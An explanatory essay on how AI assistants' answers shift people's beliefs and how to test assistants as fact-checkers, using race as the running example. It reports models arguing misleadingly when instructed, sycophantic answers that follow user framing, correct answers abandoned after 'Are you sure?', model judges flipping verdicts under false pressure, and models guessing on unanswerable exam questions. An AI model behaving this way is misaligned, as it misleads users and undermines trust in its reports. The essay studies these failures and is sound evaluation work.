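In the third experiment, the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments, whichever side it was on. It then raised belief by only 4.6 points when arguing for the theory, about two-thirds less than without the instruction, but still lowered belief by 11 points when arguing against it, almost as much as before. Part of the improvement came from the model refusing or ending up arguing against the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to support it.

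The fourth experiment compared newer models without that instruction. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 all increased belief, by 16 to 23 points on average. GPT-5.2 mostly disregarded the instruction to mislead, and belief fell by 14 points. This shows that a capable model can resist being used to mislead people, but the figures are a poor guide to choosing an assistant today because all four models now have successors.

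Costello and colleagues also found that when the AI told people it had misled them and rebutted its own false claims, their belief fell below its starting level, by about 6 points in the first experiment. This correction came from the same AI straight after the conversation, whereas people who get a wrong answer from an assistant at home rarely receive a correction.

The accuracy instruction didn't remove the effect completely, because a model can mislead people with true statements. Even in the conversations with the most accurate claims, arguing for the theory raised belief in it by 5 to 12 points. An assistant answering the race claim could pass a sentence-by-sentence check and still leave the reader believing in human subspecies, if it correctly described genetic clusters, differences in disease risk and the accuracy of self-reported race but omitted how gradual and small most of the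 differences are.

A developer who trains an assistant to change minds could also make it a worse fact-checker without intending to mislead anyone. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk with AI models about hundreds of political issues. The methods that made the models more persuasive, mainly by getting them to offer more factual claims, also tended to make those claims less accurate.

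When Costello and colleagues combined all four experiments, people who trusted AI more moved further towards whichever position the model argued for, while frequent AI users moved less. Political identity made no reliable difference to how far people moved.

In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. Encouragingly, true arguments affected sharing more than false ones did. Talking to an AI that argued against the theory made participants much less willing to share posts supporting it, while talking to one that argued for it had little effect on sharing. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe. However, nobody actually published the posts.

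### How accuracy and persuasion combine

If people move about as far towards wrong answers as towards right ones, an assistant's average benefit is easy to work out. Suppose each answer moves belief 15 points towards what it says, and 80% of the answers are right. The average gain in accuracy is

0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 15 = 9 points.

If answers move belief by *m* points and are right with probability *p*, the average gain is *m*(2*p* − 1). It is zero when half the answers are right and negative below that. If answers move belief by 15 points, raising accuracy from 80% to 95% would increase the gain from 9 points to 13.5. A more persuasive assistant with 80% accuracy would have to move belief by 22.5 points to match that, and each of its errors would do more harm.

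Suppose instead that the assistant answers correctly 70% of the time, answers wrongly 10% of the time, and says it doesn't know the other 20%. If saying it doesn't know changes nobody's beliefs, the gain is 15 × (0.7 − 0.1), which is again 9 points, but half as many people are misled. That is probably better for a fact-checker. The experiments with headlines suggest that abstentions do change beliefs somewhat, so the actual result would depend on their wording.

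The assumption that right and wrong answers are equally persuasive roughly matches He and colleagues' results for true headlines. For false headlines, wrong verdicts changed beliefs less than right ones did, so the formula would underestimate the benefit. DeVerna and colleagues' 2024 results were less favourable, because ChatGPT's errors significantly changed what people believed and its correct verdicts did not.

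The average also depends on how often people ask about each claim, because an error about a claim many people ask about misleads more of them. Whether an assistant helps also depends on what people would have done without it. A gain of 9 points over not checking would be a loss for someone who would otherwise have read a good professional fact-check.

### Claims that depend on definitions

These experiments provide little evidence about claims whose truth depends on what the words mean. Fact-checkers had already settled whether the headlines were true, and almost all the conspiracy theories were false, so the researchers could treat any shift in belief toward the correct answer as an improvement.

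For the race claim, a single rating can miss a large improvement. Someone might rate "race has a biological basis" 60 out of 100 while thinking it 60% likely that humans have subspecies and 40% likely that genes cluster roughly by continent. A good answer might change those figures to 10% and 90%, which would make both beliefs much more accurate. If asked to rate the original sentence again, the person might say 10, 60 or 90, depending on which meaning they now have in mind, so the experiment could record a large change in either direction or no change.

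*Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories* is the AI experiment closest to beliefs about race. In it, 1,224 Americans who believed such a theory either talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which tried to debunk it, or took part in one of two control conditions. The debunking conversation substantially reduced belief in the theories and made people who had started with an unfavourable view of Jews more favourable towards them. Factual correction can therefore work on beliefs tied to prejudice, but these beliefs were false on any reasonable reading, so the AI did not have to distinguish between different senses of a claim.

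An older study that didn't involve AI is more relevant to the problem of definitions. Jo Phelan, Bruce Link and Naumi Feldman (2013) gave a representative sample of 559 American adults one of several short news stories, or none. People who read about a racial difference in the genetic risk of heart attacks believed more strongly in essential differences between races than people who read that race was a social construct or read nothing. Their belief was about as strong as that of people who read a story presenting race as a genetic reality.

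The story about heart attacks concerned one disease, but readers drew a much broader conclusion from it. An assistant that correctly says "yes, some inherited disease risks differ between groups" could have the same effect if it stops there. This is a practical reason to also say how limited such differences are and which other senses of the claim they don't support.

Classroom studies suggest that fuller explanations can have the opposite effect. Brian Donovan and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 166 American pupils aged about 13 to 15 to spend a week learning about either human genetic variation or variation in climate, and then had the groups swap. The genetics lessons, which covered how much variation lies within and between racial groups, changed pupils' ideas about genetic differences and lowered their scores on measures of prejudice. Shorter computer-based lessons had similar effects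 on 176 adults and 721 biology students.

Donovan had previously found that ordinary textbook passages could instead strengthen pupils' belief in racial essentialism, the idea that members of a race share an inherited nature that makes them alike and different from others. This happened when the passages linked genetic diseases such as sickle cell disease to particular races. Together with the heart attack experiment, this suggests that which facts an assistant selects and how it qualifies them can matter as much as whether each one is true.

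The lessons differ considerably from a chatbot's answer. A week with a teacher gives pupils time to work through data and ask questions, while someone using an assistant may read three sentences. The outcomes are different too. Becoming less essentialist makes the views of someone who believes in human subspecies more accurate, but a lesson could also go too far and convince people that genes carry no information about ancestry, a mistake that a measure of prejudice wouldn't detect.

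Research on immigration and inequality shows that people can accept a correction without changing their politics. Daniel Hopkins, John Sides and Jack Citrin (2019) found that telling Americans the true size of the immigrant population, which many overestimate, did little to change their attitudes to immigration. Ilyana Kuziemko and colleagues (2015) found that information about inequality in the United States made people much more concerned about it and changed their views on the estate tax, but barely changed their views on most other policies.

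Some people may have doubted that government could fix the problem, and others may have objected to immigration for reasons unrelated to numbers. The fact-checker still hasn't failed, because people end up with more accurate beliefs about the facts.

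## Testing an assistant, and getting a better answer from one

Most of the work in testing an assistant on contested claims is preparing the answer key. Many published tests use keys taken from fact-checkers or journals, with one accepted verdict per claim. A key for claims like the one about race has to allow for more than one meaning and for honest disagreement.

### Choosing the claims and writing the key

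A reasonable test has about 100 claims on ten or so topics, such as immigration, policing, schooling and race. It should include equal numbers of well-supported findings that each political side tends to dislike. It should also mix true, false and unsettled claims, because otherwise an assistant can score well by giving the same verdict every time.

*CoVer* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested a fact-checking system on posts from X that had attracted conflicting Community Notes. The system was right 86% of the time, but the answer key marked 81% of the posts as refuted, so rejecting every post would have been right 81% of the time. The system's balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on supported and refuted posts, was only 64.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

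Next, two people separately list the senses of each claim, compare lists, and keep the senses whose verdicts could differ. They should also watch for claims with several parts. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a post saying that COVID-19 vaccines caused a rise in excess deaths. The evidence may show that deaths rose but not that vaccines were the cause. A good answer has to judge both parts, but it can often leave out a sense that the asker clearly doesn't have in mind.

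For each topic, the organisers then recruit perhaps five experts who know the evidence but hold differing views. Each expert records a verdict on every sense, with reasons, before seeing what the others wrote. The options are true, false, mixed, unknown and disputed. "Unknown" means the experts agree that the evidence can't settle the question, and "disputed" means they have read the same evidence and reached different verdicts. Before anyone votes, the organisers should decide how many experts must agree, because otherwise they could pick the threshold that gives the answer key they want.

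The system in *CoVer* has no such options. When it finds the evidence for a post insufficient, it labels the post "refuted". That fits the rules of Community Notes, but if applied to claims about race and test scores, it would label unproven claims as false.

It also helps to give the test to an expert who didn't work on the answer key. Human fact-checkers often disagree, so a perfect score may be impossible for anyone.

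### Asking each claim in several ways

The tester puts each claim to the assistant in about five forms, each in a new conversation with any memory feature turned off. For the race claim, these could be a neutral question, the reverse question ("Is race purely a social invention?"), and three versions in which the user says they believe in biological races, don't believe in them, or are unsure.

The way a user phrases an opinion can change how accurately an assistant answers. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, gave 14 open models about 42,000 factual questions, adding a right or wrong opinion in 21 different phrasings. Claiming to be an expert made little more difference than admitting to being a novice. Average accuracy fell most, from 57% to 28%, when the prompt presented a wrong answer as something "we think" and then asked what "we"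 think the answer is. Part of that drop may come from models taking the question literally, since the user has just said what "we" think. A fairer test is to write "We think X. What do you think?"

Some tests should also challenge the assistant after it has answered. Saadat and Nemzer did this in *Certainty robustness* (2026), using 200 mathematics and reasoning problems. The table shows how many answers were right before and after each challenge.

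| Model | First answer | After "Are you sure?" | After "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 166 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 49 |

A test with only one of these challenges would have made either GPT-5.2 or Claude look much steadier than it was. The pattern is more useful than the ranking, because all three models have successors and a model has less to recheck in a contested claim than in a sum.

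An assistant that never changes its answer would pass every challenge of this kind. So in some conversations, the user should be right or give evidence good enough to change the answer. Seo and colleagues found that larger models were better at resisting wrong opinions but no better at recovering from their own errors.

The tester should record the date, the model, whether search was on, and whether the answers came from the ordinary app or the developers' interface. OpenAI and Google objected to Full Fact's results partly on that last point.

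### Five separate scores

| Score | What to count | Example from the race claim |
|---|---|---|
| Senses | Important senses separated, and needless ones invented | Separates subspecies from ancestry clusters |
| Verdicts | Senses on which the verdict matches the key | "Scientists are divided on subspecies" is wrong |
| Consensus | Whether the answer gives the group, the date and the sense | "Scientists agree" fails |
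| Confidence | How well stated confidence matches results, for example by the Brier score | Needs the whole set of claims |
| Evasion | Answers with no verdict on a sense that the evidence settles | A reply about Linnaeus counts as evasive |

Adding scores for accuracy and directness together would hide what is wrong with an assistant. An accurate assistant that often evades questions could get the same total as a direct one that is often wrong, although their developers would need to fix different problems.

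### How much the numbers can show

Suppose an assistant gets 80 of the 100 claims right. If the claims are a fair sample of the ones people ask about, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.078,

or about 8 percentage points either way. For a single topic with ten claims, the margin is about 25 points, so the test can't show that an assistant is better on immigration than on schooling. Comparing 50 findings that the left dislikes with 50 that the right dislikes gives a margin of about 16 points on the difference, which is enough to detect only a large slant.

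Asking each claim in five wordings produces 500 answers, but they aren't 500 independent pieces of evidence. An assistant that gets one wording right will probably get the others right too. If the correlation between answers to the same claim is 0.6, the effective number is

500/(1 + (5 − 1) × 0.6) = 147.

The extra wordings reduce the margin of error only from 8 points to about 6.5. Using 500 different claims would have reduced it to 3.5. Even an unlimited number of wordings would give no more precision than 167 independent answers, so a tester who wants a more precise accuracy figure should add claims. The extra wordings are still necessary to find out whether the assistant gives everyone who asks the same verdict.

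A comparison of two assistants on the same test depends on the claims that only one of them gets right. Suppose the second assistant scores 86, and there are 14 such claims, ten that it gets right and four that the first gets right. Fourteen flips of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 18% of the time, so the six-point lead could easily be luck.

The scores also depend on the people who award them. Suppose two raters decide whether each answer is evasive, each calls 30% of the answers evasive, and they agree on 80%. If they were guessing at those rates, they would still agree on 0.3² + 0.7² = 58%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they filled:

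κ = (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) = 0.52.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In this example, when one rater calls an answer evasive, the other agrees only two-thirds of the time. The raters should discuss examples and tighten their definition before they score the rest. Zhang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.82 among three annotators who labelled 500 items, using a version of the measure for more than two raters. But those annotators judged whether notes support a post, which is probably easier than judging evasion.

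### Using a model as the judge

Grading five hundred answers on several scores each takes a lot of reading, so researchers often use a language model to do it. A model judge is cheap, but it may make the same mistakes as the assistant, and its grades can be inconsistent.

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a Meta study published in August, measured this instability in nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models graded borderline items on 14 tasks, such as judging whether a text was toxic or a reply to a political prompt hedged. The researchers then tried to change each verdict.

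Repeating the request, adding random characters or swapping the order of two arguments changed only 2 to 9% of verdicts, depending on the model. Up to ten rounds of scripted objections changed 25 to 71%. When another AI model wrote the objections and adapted them to the conversation, 62 to 91% changed. The most effective opening objection was a false claim that three independent reviewers all disagreed, which immediately changed about 27% of verdicts.

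Under scripted pressure, 56% to 63% of changed verdicts moved away from the correct answer, compared with 70% with the AI persuader. The study interprets this as sycophancy outweighing accurate reassessment, but the scripted objections may instead have changed verdicts more or less at random. A judge that is initially right on 60% of hard yes-or-no items and then changes verdicts at random will also make 60% of its changes in the wrong direction. Either way, arguing with a judge is a poor way to improve its verdicts.

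The hedging results are the most relevant to scoring evasion. Averaged over all kinds of pressure, GPT-5.2 kept 88.5% of its yes-or-no verdicts on hedging, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept 12.5%. That task had no answer key, so GPT-5.2 may have been steadier without being more accurate.

These figures overstate the problem for most tests, because the researchers chose borderline items on purpose and an ordinary grader gives one verdict that nobody challenges. However, the answer being graded may contain similar pressure, such as "independent experts agree that this is a balanced summary". *Jagged Judges* didn't test that, but a tester could add such a sentence to a few answers and see whether the grades rise.

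In the study, verdicts were least stable on the items the nine models had disagreed on from the start. This disagreement was a better warning sign than one model's inconsistency when asked again. A tester can therefore check answers cheaply by having models from several companies grade each one and sending any they disagree on to people. People should also grade a random sample of the answers the models agree on, because the models can all make the same mistake.

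The human sample can also be used to correct the model judge's estimate. Suppose that in this sample the judge catches 80% of evasive answers and wrongly flags 10% of direct ones. If 5% of all answers are evasive, the judge will flag 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 13.5% of them, nearly three times the true rate. Subtracting the 10% false-alarm rate and dividing by the difference between the 80% and 10% rates gives the true rate, (0.135 − 0.1)/(0.8 − 0.1) = 5%.

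### What happens when a test forces a verdict

Testers sometimes demand "yes" or "no" because one-word answers are easy to score. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) did this with debate questions, adding a nudge towards yes or no. Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3 4B, the most easily swayed of the six models, answered yes between four and five times as often when nudged towards it as when nudged away. One of the published examples asks whether cancel culture promotes accountability or suppresses free speech. That question has no yes-or-no answer, so a model limited to those two words has little besides the nudge to base its choice on.

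Models may also guess when no correct answer is available. *It noticed your question couldn't be answered. Then it answered* describes a May 2026 study in which a Stanford-led team deleted the correct option from 500 medical exam questions. Five leading models still picked a wrong option 55 to 81% of the time. The exam format encourages guessing, and so does a multiple-choice test of contested claims if "disputed" is not an option.

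The main test should let an assistant abstain. A forced choice afterwards can then separate evasion from honest doubt. Suppose an assistant declines to judge 30 claims that the answer key marks as true or false, and the tester then makes it choose. If it gets 27 right, it was withholding its verdicts, but if it gets about 15 right, it was guessing and its abstentions were reasonable.

### Steps that can improve an answer

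Someone who wants one good answer can do a small version of the same test. They can ask the assistant what the claim could mean, which experts hold the view, who surveyed those experts, and what the strongest contrary evidence is. They can then open the sources and repeat the question with the opposite slant. The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others, and the studies below tested related techniques, not the whole sequence.

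The first request should be a question. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) reports controlled experiments in which models were considerably more sycophantic when users made statements than when they asked questions. "Does race have a biological basis?" is therefore less likely to get a sycophantic answer than "I think race is obviously biological."

Mike Caulfield, who developed SIFT, a widely taught method for checking online information, has written the most detailed advice on the next steps. In *What does "Investigate the evidence" mean in the SIFT for AI proposal*, he describes more than a thousand trials with Google's AI Mode. Almost any neutral follow-up improved the answer on average, even "What should a person know about this issue?" Asking for the evidence for and against the claim was the most useful.

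In one example, Caulfield pasted into AI Mode a social media post that blamed the company Bowlero for the decline of bowling leagues. The first answer mostly restated the post. When he then asked for the evidence, AI Mode gave arguments from both sides, including an estimate that one busy Saturday of casual bowling earns more than a league does in a year. Many of the citations were to Reddit, and Caulfield advises tracing such a figure to its source before relying on it. Pasting in the post first still helped, because when he asked for the evidence without it, AI Mode drifted towards whether Bowlero was a good place to go bowling.

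Caulfield graded the trials with an automated rater he had built, and the article gives no figures for the improvement. The results are a practitioner's report and depend on how good the rater was. The for-and-against question can also create false balance on a settled point. A prompt he gives students in *SIFT for AI* reduces that risk by requesting a table that lists each piece of evidence with its rebuttal and rates its strength.

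Caulfield has also put these habits into Deep Background, a set of instructions about 3,500 words long that a user gives to an ordinary assistant. AACE, an association for educational computing, explains that the user enters a short claim, types "another round" to make the assistant check its own work, then asks for a "source table" and a "context report".

Deep Background's best-known success came from separating two senses of a claim. PolitiFact had reported that Grokipedia was wrong to say that physics is traditionally the first award presented at the Nobel ceremony, because the prize for medicine comes first. In *We're not taking the fact-checking powers of AI seriously enough*, Caulfield describes how Deep Background distinguished the order in which the prizes are announced, medicine first, from the order in which they are presented, physics first. PolitiFact confirmed this with the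 Nobel Foundation and corrected its article. The free version of AI Mode got the same claim wrong, while the paid version got it right without the special prompt. This is one case, and we would be less likely to hear about failures.

Controlled studies give some support to asking an assistant for the other side. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged COVID-19 claims after hearing either two AI systems argue opposite sides or a single AI consultant. Those who heard the debate judged more accurately, although they couldn't look at the sources.

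*The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 people. It found that people tend to choose search terms that match what they already believe, usually without meaning to, and the results then keep them from changing their minds. The same happened with answers from ChatGPT, even though these mentioned the opposing view. In a fairly small study, people were prompted to do a second search and again chose their own terms, and this didn't help. That finding is compatible with Caulfield's result, because his follow-ups were neutral.

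In another of these studies, people searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, which left the two groups' views 1.67 points apart on a seven-point scale. When they first considered how the opposite search might have changed their minds, the gap fell to 0.87. They only imagined the other search, so running it might do more. Showing people broader results also helped, and they found those results just as useful and relevant.

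Telling an assistant not to be sycophantic is less reliable. Bhalla and Gligorić found that this instruction helped some models and made others worse. Having the model consider what it would say if the user had suggested the opposite, and then answer from general knowledge, worked better. With ten worked examples in the prompt, the user's suggestion had almost no effect on most models, though Claude Haiku 4.5 overcorrected and leaned further against the user. The study measured whether answers were consistent, not whether they were right. An ordinary user won't supply ten examples, so comparing answers from two separate conversations is a more practical check.

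Asking "Are you sure?" is a poor substitute for any of this. When asked, GPT-5.2 abandoned 72 correct answers and corrected only six wrong ones.

### An illustrative exchange about race

This exchange is an illustration, not a record of a real conversation.

The user begins, "Does race have a biological basis? First tell me what that could mean, then give a verdict on each meaning." The assistant answers:

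"It could mean four main things. If it means that humans divide into subspecies, I'm at least 95% confident it's false. If it means that people's genes form clusters roughly matching the continents, it's true, though the differences are small and mostly gradual. If it means that inherited differences cause the gaps between racial groups, the answer depends on the gap. Inherited differences explain some differences in disease risk but probably not most health gaps, and nobody has shown that they explain gaps in behaviour or test scores. If it means that being treated as a member of a race can affect your health, it's true."

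The user asks which experts reject the idea that humans have subspecies, who surveyed them and when. The assistant replies, "Wagner and colleagues surveyed anthropologists, most of them in the United States, in 2013. Of the 1,918 professionals who answered, 86% rejected the idea. Only about 8% of the people invited took part, and I haven't found a comparable percentage for geneticists." The assistant links to the paper, where the user finds the figure.

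Next the user asks for the strongest evidence against the verdict on subspecies. The assistant answers, "A computer can sort people into rough continental groups from their genes alone, and genetic distance jumps slightly at oceans, the Himalayas and the Sahara. A very loose definition of subspecies would cover those groups, but also many smaller populations. I'd change my verdict if new data showed sharp boundaries or long separation between the continental groups."

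Finally, the user opens two new conversations. In one, the user writes, "I think race is obviously biological. Am I right?" The assistant replies, "Not if you mean that humans have subspecies, because they don't. You're right that genes carry information about where a person's ancestors lived, and that this overlaps roughly with racial categories."

In the other, the user writes, "I think race is purely a social invention. Am I right?" The assistant replies, "You're right that the categories are social and that humans have no subspecies. But genes carry information about where a person's ancestors lived, and that ancestry overlaps roughly with the categories."

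The two replies begin with different points, but their conclusions about subspecies and ancestry are the same. If one had included the claim that scientists are divided over subspecies, the user would have had good reason to go back to the sources before believing either.
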